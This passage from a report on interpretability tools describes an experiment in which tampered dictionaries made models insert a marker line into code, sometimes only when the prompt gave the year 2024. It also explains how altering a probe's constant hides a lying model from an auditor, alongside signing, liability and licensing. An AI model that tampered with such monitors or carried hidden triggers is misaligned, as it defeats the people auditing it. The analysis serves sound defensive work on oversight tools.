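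The models wrote programs for 139 tasks that had not been used to alter the dictionaries. Without a dictionary, or with the original one, they never added the line.

| Model | Layers tested | Programs containing the line, median across layers (range) | Programs that printed it when run, median | Tasks where the line appeared for 2024 but not 2023, median (best layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 92.4% (84.2–98.6%) | 90.6% | 9.0% (98.6%) |
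| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 87.8% (66.9–95.0%) | 83.8% | 10.1% (38.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.1% (50.4–97.8%) | 70.1% | 14.0% (68.3%) |

The last column comes from a second set of dictionaries, which were supposed to add the line only if the prompt gave the current year as 2024. This mostly worked badly. With Gemma, it was nearly perfect at layer 6 but succeeded on only 7.9% of tasks at layer 10. However, an attacker can choose which layer's dictionary to publish, so they need only one layer that works.

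A victim who ran the usual checks might not notice the tampering. The altered dictionaries changed the share of tasks solved by a median of only 1.4 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 for Qwen. Llama solved more tasks with the altered dictionary than with the original, so the altered one would have looked better. Ahlers and colleagues also measured dictionary quality at three layers per model. Reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2%, and the average number of active features hardly changed. Loss recovered changed by about half a percentage point or less for Gemma and Llama.

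Qwen was the exception, because loss recovered fell at all three layers. At layer 19 it fell from 76.8% to 60.5%. Even this drop would alert only someone who knew the original score, since scores for untouched Qwen dictionaries vary widely from layer to layer.

The team made one altered dictionary of each kind per layer and tested one marker line on one kind of task. It did not search for the strongest attack, so a determined attacker could probably build a stronger one.

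### Tools that only read

A tool that only reads activations cannot change the model's output. If h is the activations it reads and F is all the later layers, the output is F(h) with or without the tool. An inserted dictionary replaces h with its reconstruction, D′(z), so the output becomes F(D′(z)), and whoever controls D′ has some control over the output.

Goodfire's method of steering is much closer to reading than it may appear. It adds back the error ε, which the user calculates with the same altered decoder, so ε = h − D′(z). After a change to feature j,

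h′ = D′(z′) + ε = h + (z′ⱼ − zⱼ)d′ⱼ,

where d′ⱼ is the feature's direction in the altered decoder. If the user changes no feature, the tampering cancels out and the model behaves normally. If the user changes one, only that feature's direction matters. The Humboldt team tested only full replacement, but it follows from the formula that an attacker would have to guess which features people will steer with. Features for honesty or refusal would be reasonable guesses.

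Tampering with a reading tool can still deceive the auditor. If a linear probe gives a statement a total score of 3, it reports a 95% chance that the statement is false. If someone lowers the probe's constant b by 10, the score drops to −7 and the reported chance to 0.1%. The model's answers stay the same, and the auditor clears a model that is lying. The distinction also matters less if software acts on the reading automatically, for instance by blocking any answer a probe flags.

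### Files that can run code

Any tool can be dangerous to load, even one that only reads. Many makers save their tools with pickle, a standard format in the Python programming language. Loading a pickle file runs the instructions in it, which can include commands unrelated to the tool. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that prints a taunt and then loads the data the user expected. Without the taunt, the user would see no sign that anything else had happened. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a command that deletes everything on the machine. Its list of vulnerable formats includes joblib, which people often use to save simple classifiers such as probes.

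Well-known tools come in this format too. The file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50* is a 4.3-gigabyte pickle. Hugging Face's scanner found that it calls three pieces of outside code, all routine for rebuilding tables of numbers, and marked it "Safe". Hugging Face warns that the scanner is not foolproof and that users are responsible for their own checks. The label also refers only to code, so a dictionary with an altered decoder could get the same label because it contains ordinary numbers.

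The safetensors format avoids the problem because it stores numbers without instructions. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside security review found no critical flaw that would let a file run arbitrary code. Hugging Face advises against using pickle files in production. If a tool exists only as a pickle, a user can load it with Fickling, which blocks any outside code not on an approved list, as Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) explains.

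### Knowing which file you have

A file in a safe format can still contain numbers that differ from the ones the maker released. Users can detect some tampering with a checksum, or hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single number in a dictionary gives a completely different code. But if the maker posts the checksum next to the file, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace both.

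A digital signature is harder to fake because it ties the hash to a key that only the maker holds. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how checking the signature reveals any change since signing. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) introduced free software for signing models in any format, which should work equally well for dictionaries and probes. They point out that hosting sites don't show whether an uploaded model matches the one its maker trained. They recommend checking the signature every time someone uses the model, including when it is uploaded to a hosting site and when a company builds it into an application.

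Signing has begun to spread among large companies. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But a signature gives no protection unless someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to arrange that check themselves when they download a model.

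Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, argue that a hosting site's security guarantees don't automatically survive when someone copies a file to a mirror, a company's internal store or another host. A signature travels with the file, but it has to cover every file in the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack, made through the templates and settings around a model, that signing only the weights did not prevent. A probe's alarm threshold may well be in a separate settings file, and anyone who can edit that file can stop the probe from raising alarms without changing its signed weights.

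Even a complete signature shows only where a file came from. An attacker who publishes an altered dictionary under their own name can sign it too, so users still have to decide whether they trust the maker.

Pinning means downloading one exact revision of a tool and staying with it. This protects users if someone later replaces the file, but it also cuts them off from corrections. Goodfire's Llama dictionary had gone through 36 recorded changes within months, and anyone who pinned the first upload of Goodfire's R1 dictionaries would have kept an incorrect version. Someone still has to watch the page and decide when to update.

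### Testing with the tool in place

Users should run the model with and without the dictionary anyway to check the dictionary's quality, and doing so may also expose tampering. Ahlers and colleagues suggest including a trusted dictionary in the comparison but have not tested how well this would work. Users should compare the answers themselves, since the number of correct programs barely changed for two of the models. An unexplained print line that appears only when the dictionary is in place would be easy to spot.

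A hidden trigger is much harder to find. A tester using the altered dictionary for Gemma's layer 6 would have seen nothing wrong if every prompt gave the year as 2023. Testers can vary details that shouldn't affect the task, such as dates and formatting, but they can't try every variation.

The test also has to use the tool the way the finished application does. If the tester adds the error back, an altered dictionary will pass. Users also can't check a dictionary by remaking it, as they can with a lens. A signature from a trusted maker is probably the best protection against tampering, and tests are the best protection against honest mistakes.

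### A bank with a faulty probe

Suppose that early in 2027 a bank in the European Union uses Google's Gemma 3 27B to build a system that reads loan applicants' documents and rates how likely the applicants are to repay. Because the model sometimes invents details, the bank adds a probe from Hugging Face to detect them. A university researcher trained the probe on encyclopedia-style answers and published it under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence. In the probe's description, the researcher promises that it catches 96% of invented details, but it catches 73% on loan documents.

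If the system handles 10,000 applications and invents a damaging detail in 100 of them, the probe misses 27 of those details instead of the four the bank expected. In one case, the model invents a missed payment. The bank refuses the mortgage, and the applicant loses the house they had agreed to buy.

The applicant's complaint is against the bank, which made the decision and chose to rely on the probe. The applicant would probably use ordinary contract or negligence law, or data protection law. The bank could then try to recover its costs from three other parties.

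The licence protects the researcher. Like most open-source licences, it provides the work "as is", without any warranty. The bank could argue that the researcher was careless to publish the 96% figure. The outcome would depend on national law, but a court might well ask why the bank never tried the probe on its own documents.

Hugging Face is better protected. Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), people download files at their own risk, and the person who uploads a file is solely responsible for it. The company limits its liability for free services to $50, except in cases such as fraud or gross negligence, and users have one year to bring a claim. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service*, a page that tracks those terms, had recorded no change by 21 October 2026. Uploaders promise that their content is not misleading, but they make that promise to Hugging Face, not to the bank. The $50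 limit also covers what either side owes "any third party", so the researcher might try to use it against the bank, but a court probably wouldn't read a contract between the researcher and Hugging Face that way.

Google's model generated the false claim of a missed payment, though Google did not make the probe. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* also provide the model "as is". They make users responsible for deciding whether the model suits their purpose and for its output, and they exclude damages as far as the law allows. A bank that used a general-purpose model to judge mortgage applicants would struggle to argue that these terms misled it.

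Under the terms as written, then, the bank bears nearly all of the loss. No court appears to have ruled on any of these terms in a dispute over an interpretability tool, and each set has exceptions for liability that the law doesn't allow a party to exclude.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes. By building its own rating system, the bank would probably become the "provider" of a high-risk system, the party that must show the system meets the Act's requirements. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems does not cover high-risk ones, so publishing its own code would not exempt the bank.

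The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on the European Commission's help site, gives the current text of the rule on suppliers. Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a tool or component for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It exempts people who make tools or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels policy institute CERRE, describes this as the only exemption.

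The researcher in the example therefore doesn't have to sign an agreement with the bank or help it. The bank's duties stay the same, so it would have to find out for itself how the researcher trained and tested the probe. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 89* only encourages makers of open-source tools to publish model cards and similar documents.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, even under an open-source licence. Read literally, the rule would require Google and the bank to have a written agreement about Gemma, although Google does not know who downloads it. The Gemma terms might count as one, but they do not provide for any of the help that paragraph 4 describes. A court might treat a natural language autoencoder as a component, like a probe, or as a general-purpose model, because half of it is a retrained copy of a complete language model. The exemption may also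 not cover Goodfire's Llama dictionary, because it is released under Meta's own licence.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The law also made breaches of paragraph 4 punishable by fines.

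Systems already in use on the new date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The bank's system, launched early in 2027, might therefore stay outside the rules for years. It is unclear whether replacing the faulty probe would count as a significant change. Even when the rules apply, fines go to the authorities, and Article 25 does not compensate the applicant or the bank.

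### What the new product liability law adds

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. The 1985 directive still governs older products, including the dictionaries and probes described so far, if product liability law applies to such tools at all.

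The new directive would not help in the mortgage case. The bank could not claim because only natural persons can. The applicant could not claim for the lost house purchase because it is a purely financial loss, and the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. The applicant would have a claim only if the refusal had caused one of these kinds of damage, such as diagnosed depression.

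A different accident at the same bank would be covered. Suppose the bank also runs an online vault for customers' family photographs, managed by the same AI system, and the probe fails to flag an invented request to delete some of them, so a customer loses private data. The bank would count as the system's manufacturer and would be liable for a defective component it had built in. If technical complexity made the defect too difficult to prove, a court would have to presume it once the customer had shown that it was likely. The bank could not rely on its terms of service, because no contract can limit liability to the injured person.

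The customer could also claim against the maker of the probe, unless the maker is exempt. The European Union directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial activity". A university researcher who publishes a probe as part of their research would normally be exempt, but a company might not be, because supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity. Goodfire, for example, gave away its Llama dictionaries and offered their labels through its Ember service, so a court could regard the free files as part of its business. The same could apply to any start-up that publishes tools to attract customers.

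It is unclear whether a probe even counts as software under the directive. According to the directive's recitals, which the legal site Lexaris reproduces, neither information nor mere source code is a product. A probe consists of a few thousand weights and a constant, and it does nothing until someone else's program multiplies the weights by an activation. A court could treat it as a component of that program or as information the bank chose to use. A dictionary inserted into a running model looks more like a working component, as the Humboldt experiment showed.

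The host faces less risk of liability. An online platform can be liable if it lets consumers make contracts with traders at a distance and then fails to identify a responsible business, but a bank downloading a free file is not a consumer making such a contract.

If the bank compensates the customer, it can try to recover money from anyone else who is liable under the directive. A small software company can protect itself by having the bank waive this right in a contract. No court has decided whether the standard text of an open-source licence amounts to such a waiver.

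A maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would be hard to use for the 96% figure, since a trial on some loan documents would have exposed the problem. It might be stronger for a hidden trigger in a dictionary, because nobody has a reliable way to find one.

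If someone else tampered with the file after its release, the maker has a simpler defence. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when the file was released. A signed hash from the release date would be good evidence, because anyone could check the file on the bank's machine against it.

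## Licence terms for tools built on Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The researcher in the mortgage example published a probe for Gemma 3 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with few conditions, but Google publishes Gemma 3 under stricter terms. The researcher was free to leave out those terms only if a model's terms do not apply to probes made for it. They almost certainly apply to an NLA, because it contains a retrained copy of the model. It is unclear whether they apply to lenses, dictionaries and probes, and the makers of these tools have made different choices about whether to include the model's terms.

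The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), advises companies to start with the licence, because developers of open models increasingly write their own. Cooley does not discuss interpretability tools. The closest question it addresses is whether a model trained on material under a Creative Commons ShareAlike licence, which requires people to share works based on the original under the same terms, must also carry that licence. Cooley calls this "a fact-specific analysis". A dictionary trained on a model's activations raises much the same question, and for now any answer depends on how one interprets the licences' wording.

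### Three sets of terms

Meta's *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) has two rules that matter to toolmakers. Anyone who distributes Llama, a derivative work of it, or a product or service that contains either must supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". Anyone who uses Llama, or its "outputs or results", to create, train or improve an AI model and then distributes that model must begin the model's name with "Llama", even if the model contains no part of Llama. Meta defines neither "derivative works" nor "AI model". Meta used the same wording in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025).

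Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.3 came out need separate permission from Meta to use it. Google would therefore need permission to train a dictionary on Llama 3.3, but Anthropic and Goodfire did not.

For Gemma 3 and earlier models, Google attaches conditions to "Model Derivatives", which it defines as:

1. modifications to Gemma;
2. "works based on Gemma";
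3. any other machine learning model that someone creates by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or output, "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma".

Google counts a model distilled from Gemma, meaning one trained to imitate it, as a "Model Derivative", but does not count Gemma's output itself. Anyone who publishes a Model Derivative must give users a copy of the terms, put Google's use restrictions into an enforceable agreement with them, and mark any modified files. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* forbids using a Model Derivative, or letting others use one, for purposes such as infringing copyright or promoting illegal activities.

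Apache 2.0 is much looser. Anyone who passes on the licensed work or a derivative must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The company Unsloth, for example, includes the Apache License with its copy of Qwen3.5 9B. People may use the work for any purpose and put different terms on their own changes. The licence's definition of derivative works excludes anything that remains separable from the original. The drafters had ordinary software in mind, but the exclusion suits a tool that sits in its own file and only reads a model's activations.

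### NLAs and lenses

Anthropic's NLA for Llama 3.3 70B consists of two retrained copies of Llama, one truncated. Both contain modified Llama weights, so all of Meta's conditions apply. The first copy's name, Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av, follows Meta's naming rule. Anthropic's two Gemma NLAs are modified versions of Gemma, so they clearly count as Model Derivatives. An NLA for a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 is also a derivative work, but its maker only has to include the licence, keep the notices and mark the changes.

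A model's licence can also impose a condition on an NLA that contains no part of that model, because the NLA's maker usually starts by training it on summaries that another model wrote. If Llama 3.3 wrote the summaries for a Qwen NLA, the maker would have used Llama's outputs to train an AI model, and the NLA's name would have to begin with "Llama". Cooley notes that some developers are stricter and forbid using a model's outputs to train a competing model.

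A Jacobian lens is a table of averages, with nearly 17 million numbers for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It contains no copied weights, and nobody can run Llama from it. It is more like a set of measurements of Llama than a copy, so it is doubtful that a lens counts as a derivative work under Meta's licence, or as an AI model that must have "Llama" in its name.

For Gemma 3, the lens is not a modification, and its maker does not intend it to perform like Gemma, so the remaining question is whether it is one of the "works based on Gemma". It is in the everyday sense, since nobody could have calculated its numbers without Gemma. But in copyright law, a work based on another usually has to include some of the other's creative expression, and a table of measurements probably doesn't.

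### Dictionaries and probes

Meta's rule requiring "Llama" in the name probably covers a dictionary, because a dictionary is a small neural network trained on the results of running Llama. Goodfire itself calls its Llama 3.3 dictionary an "interpreter model". Meta's other conditions, including the requirement to pass on the licence, apply only if the dictionary is a derivative work, which is doubtful because it contains none of Llama's weights.

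Google's wording is harder to apply. A dictionary for Gemma 3 is a machine learning model that learns from activations, which come from Gemma's operations and may even count as its output. But it is unclear whether the dictionary's maker trains it to "perform similarly to Gemma".

A dictionary trained on Gemma's activations arguably counts as a model derivative under Google's terms, which cover models made to perform similarly to Gemma. The dictionary is trained to reproduce those activations as closely as possible, and its makers judge it by how well Gemma still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Google's definition also expressly includes distillation methods that use "intermediate data representations", which activations are.

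The case against seems stronger. Google's wording is about how the new model itself performs, and a dictionary can't predict text without Gemma. Google mentions intermediate representations as one means of distillation, but the purpose of distillation is to produce a substitute for the original model, which a dictionary can't be.

Transcoders and tuned lenses come closer to imitating the model. A transcoder imitates one of the model's MLPs, so it performs like a small part of the model. A tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output. If a court read "similarly" broadly, it could include these tools more easily than an ordinary dictionary.

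Google could instead argue that a dictionary is a work based on Gemma. But if that phrase covered everything made with Gemma's help, it would already cover distilled models, and Google would not have needed to mention them separately. Courts generally try to give each part of a contract some effect, which favours a narrower meaning. California law governs the terms, and as a last resort its courts read unclear wording against the party responsible for it, which here would be Google.

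A probe has the weakest connection to the model. It produces a single score, which is nothing like what Gemma does. Meta's naming rule is the only clause here with much chance of applying to it. If a simple classifier counts as an AI model, a researcher who publishes a lie-detection probe for Llama must begin its name with "Llama".

Whether a dictionary is a Model Derivative matters little to most users, because they need the model to run the tool and have already accepted the model's terms. In the mortgage example, Google's terms applied to the bank whatever licence the researcher chose. It matters more to the dictionary's maker, who is in breach if the dictionary is a Model Derivative and they publish it without Google's restrictions. Google could then end the agreement, and the maker would have to delete Gemma and every Model Derivative, including the dictionary. Meta's equivalent clause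 requires people to delete only the Llama materials themselves.

### What makers have chosen

Anyone who uses Goodfire's Llama 3.3 dictionary agrees to Meta's licence, and the dictionary's name begins with "Llama". This cautious approach avoids a dispute with Meta, but it applies Meta's rules to a file that they may not otherwise cover.

The Fudan team reportedly released Llama Scope under Apache 2.0. That choice would make sense on the view that a dictionary is a separate work, but it wouldn't remove any condition that Meta had validly imposed, because the team can only grant rights that it has. Neuronpedia put the MIT licence, which is also permissive, on its collection of Jacobian lenses for models from several developers. Users can't tell from the licence alone whether Neuronpedia thinks lenses inherit no conditions from the models or just claims few rights over its own contribution.

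solarkyle drew a distinction between models. The card describes the Gemma lenses as derived from Gemma's weights and subject to the Gemma Terms of Use, and the Qwen lens as derived from a model under Apache 2.0. This follows the principle that a lens inherits the conditions of its target, but it applies the wrong terms. The Gemma lenses are for Gemma 4, and the Gemma terms refer users of Gemma 4 to a separate licence. In Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), the company announced that this licence would be Apache 2.0.

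The mistake probably has less effect than it seems. The Gemma terms restrict the use of "Gemma", which they define by a list of models, and Gemma 4 has its own licence. Read literally, the restrictions therefore cover little of a Gemma 4 lens. But a cautious user who reads only the card would think Google's prohibited-use policy applied, and might avoid work that Google allows.

The confusion is understandable. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, namton1727 pointed out that the download page for Gemma 4 E4B, one of solarkyle's target models, gave Apache 2.0 as the licence but did not include its text. For one Google model it hosts, NVIDIA lists its own trial terms and model licence, then adds Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma policy as further information. A reader can't easily tell which of these would prevail.

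One of solarkyle's lenses is for a copy of Gemma 4 12B that someone else had altered to refuse fewer requests. A user would have to check Google's terms and any terms added by the person who altered the model or by solarkyle. Cooley recommends that companies trace the licensing history of any modified model they get, and the same advice makes sense for tools.

*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen AI, 2026) is the simplest case. The target model and the dictionary are both under Apache 2.0, so it hardly matters whether the dictionary inherits the model's licence terms. Hugging Face's family tree of models still shows the dictionary as a fine-tuned version of Qwen, although it is a separate network with no Qwen weights in it. Anyone who relied on that tree to find derivative works would wrongly include the dictionary.

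| Tool | Target model's licence | What the maker applied to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 licence | Llama 3.3 licence |
| Neuronpedia's lens collection | Several | MIT |
| solarkyle's lenses for Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Gemma Terms of Use |
| Kroonen AI's dictionary for Qwen3.5 9B | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba's dictionaries for Qwen3 30B | Apache 2.0 | A licence named "qwen" and a usage warning |

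### Qwen-Scope's warning

In the last row, the model's developer put tighter restrictions on the tool than on the model. Qwen-Scope, which Alibaba released in spring 2026, has 14 sets of dictionaries for seven models, three from the Qwen3 series and four from Qwen3.5. According to Qwen, all the open Qwen3.5 models are under Apache 2.0, and the three Qwen3 models have the same licence. People may use the models for any lawful purpose, including commercial ones, and may modify them.

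The dictionaries have different terms. Qwen's card for the larger Qwen3 30B set lists the licence as "other", with the name "qwen". A section headed "Caution" prohibits people from using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also bans using them to produce and spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values", such as pornographic, violent, discriminatory and incendiary content. Violators lose their authorisation automatically, and the project's owner has the final say on what the statement means. Qwen put the same text on the card for its Qwen3.5 27B dictionaries.

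The ban on interfering with capabilities is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own advice. In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud invites users to be creative and recommends the dictionaries for controlling a model's answers, sorting data and improving training. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe doing all three in the technical report, *Qwen-Scope*. They suppressed a feature for Chinese to stop a model from switching to Chinese in an English answer. They also strengthened features for repetition until a model repeated itself endlessly, then used those answers in training as examples of what to avoid.

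A company that did the same for its customer-service chatbot would be changing what the model does, and not for scientific research. Alibaba presumably doesn't object, since it promotes this use. "Interfere" probably means to damage a model or remove its safeguards, but the statement doesn't define the word, and Alibaba has reserved the right to interpret it.

The rule on content could also restrict safety work. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that a model's training examples rarely activated, then generated new examples to activate them. Training on 4,000 of these and 4,000 ordinary safety examples gave a safety score of 77.75%, compared with 71.75% for 8,000 ordinary examples. A company using this method might have to generate harmful requests. The warning refers to people who "fabricate, generate, and disseminate" such material, so examples kept within the company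 may be acceptable.

Auditors who study censorship have the most reason to worry. "Socialist core values" is an official Chinese list that includes patriotism and harmony, and Chinese rules on generative AI require providers to uphold it. In the study described earlier, Jiralerspong and Bricken used their own dictionary to weaken a Qwen feature for agreement with the Communist Party, and got a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. Someone who published the same result with Qwen-Scope might be spreading information that Alibaba considers contrary to socialist core values. The exception for scientific research appears in the part about model capabilities and may not cover the part about content.

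It is also unclear whether the warning is part of the licence. The label "qwen" is not the name of a standard licence. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), written for an earlier 72-billion-parameter model, has no comparable rule on content. It requires anyone who uses Qwen to train an AI model and then distributes that model to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen". The courts of Hangzhou decide disputes under Chinese law. A breach does not end the agreement automatically, but Alibaba may terminate it. If Qwen-Scope has the same licence, the warning on the card goes well beyond its terms. A third document, Alibaba's *Model Governance*, states that people must not use Qwen to cause harm.

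People who don't want to accept the warning can use an outsider's dictionary or make their own, because Apache 2.0 allows anyone to record Qwen's activations. Kroonen AI made one in about four hours on a single consumer graphics card, including the time to collect the activations. It has 16,384 features for one layer and was trained on about 50 million tokens of public text. Alibaba's dictionaries, by Deng and colleagues, have about 64,000 features for each of the 32 layers of the corresponding base model. They were trained on text from Alibaba's pretraining data, which outsiders can't get. Alibaba Cloud gives the amount as 500 million tokens. An auditor who avoids the warning may therefore have to use a less detailed tool.

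Apache 2.0 may not remain the standard licence for Qwen models. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, has a custom licence. Toolmakers will have to check each model's licence, since models in the same family can have different ones.

### Free tools for gated weights

The developer of a gated model controls who may download the weights, but not who may download a tool made for them. Someone with access to the weights can train a dictionary and post it on an open page. Users of the Gemma lenses still need Gemma and have to accept its licence on a different page, as solarkyle reminds them.

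A researcher who has the tool but not the model's weights can compare the directions of two features or read their labels, but can't apply the tool to a new conversation. If a developer restricts access to the weights, researchers whom it turns away or who can't accept its terms therefore can't do most audits, even when every tool is freely available.

Someone with access to a model could also record its activations and publish them separately, and someone without access could then train a probe or dictionary on them. The Gemma terms may allow this. Google claims no rights in output, which it defines as the "information content output" that results from operating Gemma, and this could include activations. Meta's naming rule would still apply to an AI model trained on Llama's activations, at least for people who have accepted the licence.

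NLAs are models as well as tools. The first half of Anthropic's Llama NLA is a complete language model, so anyone who downloads it gets altered Llama weights without visiting Meta's page. The licence still applies, because Meta treats anyone who uses any part of Llama as having agreed to it. Google likewise defines Gemma as the same model "regardless of the source that you obtained it from". But if the NLA is on an open page, the developer can no longer control who gets the weights by restricting access on its own page.

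### When a website counts as distribution

People without suitable hardware can use tools on sites such as Neuronpedia, which runs the model and the tool together. Google counts hosting Gemma this way as distribution, which it defines to include making Gemma "or its functionality" available through a website or programming interface. A site that lets visitors steer Gemma 3 or read its activations must therefore include Google's use restrictions in its own terms and give visitors a copy of the agreement. It doesn't have to add the notice file required with downloads.

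Meta's conditions also cover a service that contains Llama. A site with a live Llama NLA must display "Built with Llama" and include the licence. Apache 2.0's conditions apply to people who distribute copies, so a site that runs Qwen on its own machines and returns only results has no such duties. A host that offers the same tool for Llama, Gemma and Qwen may therefore have three different sets of obligations.

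A site's duties also depend on what it lets visitors do. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* lets them browse the features of an Alibaba dictionary, but has not enabled searches that would run their own text through the model. A site that showed only saved results like these for a Gemma 3 dictionary would be showing output, which is not a Model Derivative, and arguably would not be offering Gemma's functionality. The duties would begin when the site let visitors enter new text.

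This gives small hosts a reason to offer only saved results, and running a model also costs more. Saved results are much less useful to an auditor, because they show when a feature was active on someone else's text, and the auditor usually wants to know about the conversation in which a model misbehaved.

### Could a developer enforce the terms?

Developers have seldom tried to enforce their licence terms. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that people regularly broke such terms, but that no developer had asked a court for damages or an order to stop. Some had suspended users' accounts, which doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded the weights from using them.

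Henderson, a computer scientist, and Lemley, a law professor, think developers have good reason not to enforce their licence terms. Under US law, copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because they are functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing. If so, it is unclear what the developer is licensing. A developer could claim breach of contract instead, but US copyright law can override contract claims that would give the developer the exclusive rights copyright denies it. Henderson and Lemley expect clauses against competitors to be even harder to enforce than clauses against harmful use.

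*Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) argues that weights and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text or other data) fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works. Activations are also lists of numbers that a model computes to function. If McCabe is right, a dictionary trained on activations is not a derivative work in the copyright sense, and Meta could apply most of its licence conditions to it only through a contract. But McCabe also points out that companies have gained exclusive control over what their models learn despite these limits on copyright.

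European law might give developers another way to protect their models. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* notes that several legal scholars doubt that copyright protects models in the EU, but suggests that the EU's separate database right might. This right protects those who invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. Only companies and individuals based in the EU qualify, so Google's Californian company and Alibaba would have difficulty using it.

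The same doubts apply to the toolmakers' own licences. If Llama's billions of weights are too functional for copyright, so are the numbers in a tool's dictionary. Alibaba's threat to withdraw authorisation for Qwen-Scope matters only if people need that authorisation. Chinese courts might rule differently from American ones, and a host such as Hugging Face can remove a file without a court ruling.

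Complaints about licence terms may lead to little action, as in a dispute over a retrained Qwen model. A member of the public reported on Qwen's page for Qwen3.5 2B that a company called NemoStation had retrained the model and released it under a licence that forbids competing products. The person asked Alibaba to investigate and, if necessary, have the retrained model taken down. Qwen did not reply in the thread.

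The complaint was wrong to say that Apache 2.0 forbids extra restrictions on derivative works. The licence lets people put different terms on their own versions if they meet its conditions. NemoStation would still be in breach if it had failed to include the original licence, as the complaint also alleged. The maker of a dictionary for an Apache-licensed model has at least as much freedom to set terms, and could forbid commercial use of the dictionary even though the model's licence allows commercial use of the model.

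Henderson and Lemley warn that even unenforced terms discourage good-faith research. A university's lawyers may not let a student publish a dictionary, even if nobody is likely to sue. Asking for guidance doesn't always help. In *How are you handling Gemma's license for commercial apps?*, someone asked about packaging Gemma with an application. The person who answered quoted the relevant clause but declined to confirm whether the plan complied, because that would be legal interpretation. For Gemma 3, Google could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence on interpretability tools next to the one stating that output is not a Model Derivative.

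## Models whose weights are closed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their strongest models on their own machines, so outsiders need the developer's consent, or a regulator's order, to see any activations. Without either, an outsider can't make a dictionary for Claude and so has no licence to choose for one.

### What an ordinary interface returns

A customer who sends Claude or Gemini a question gets text back. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities, which indicate the probabilities the model assigned to various next tokens. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as access to only the model's output. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as log-probabilities or hidden activations. White-box access includes activations, gradients and the ability to retrain the model.

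Dictionaries, probes and NLAs all learn from recorded activations, and a Jacobian lens also needs gradients. No amount of text can replace these, because models with different activations can give identical answers. Suppose Google rotated every activation h in a model with a matrix R and adjusted the weights to compensate. At the last step, the model would compute

(W_U Rᵀ)(R h) = W_U h,

because RᵀR cancels out. The answers would be the same as before, but every feature would have a new direction. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which version they are using, so they can't work out the directions.

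Log-probabilities reveal a little more. If a model has 256,000 possible tokens but only 2,304 numbers in each activation, its lists of 256,000 scores can vary in at most 2,304 independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete lists can count these independent ways and learn the length of the activation. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a way for evaluators to discover details that a developer keeps secret. But the method exposes only the final layer, and that layer's rotation remains unknown.

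### What Anthropic keeps for itself

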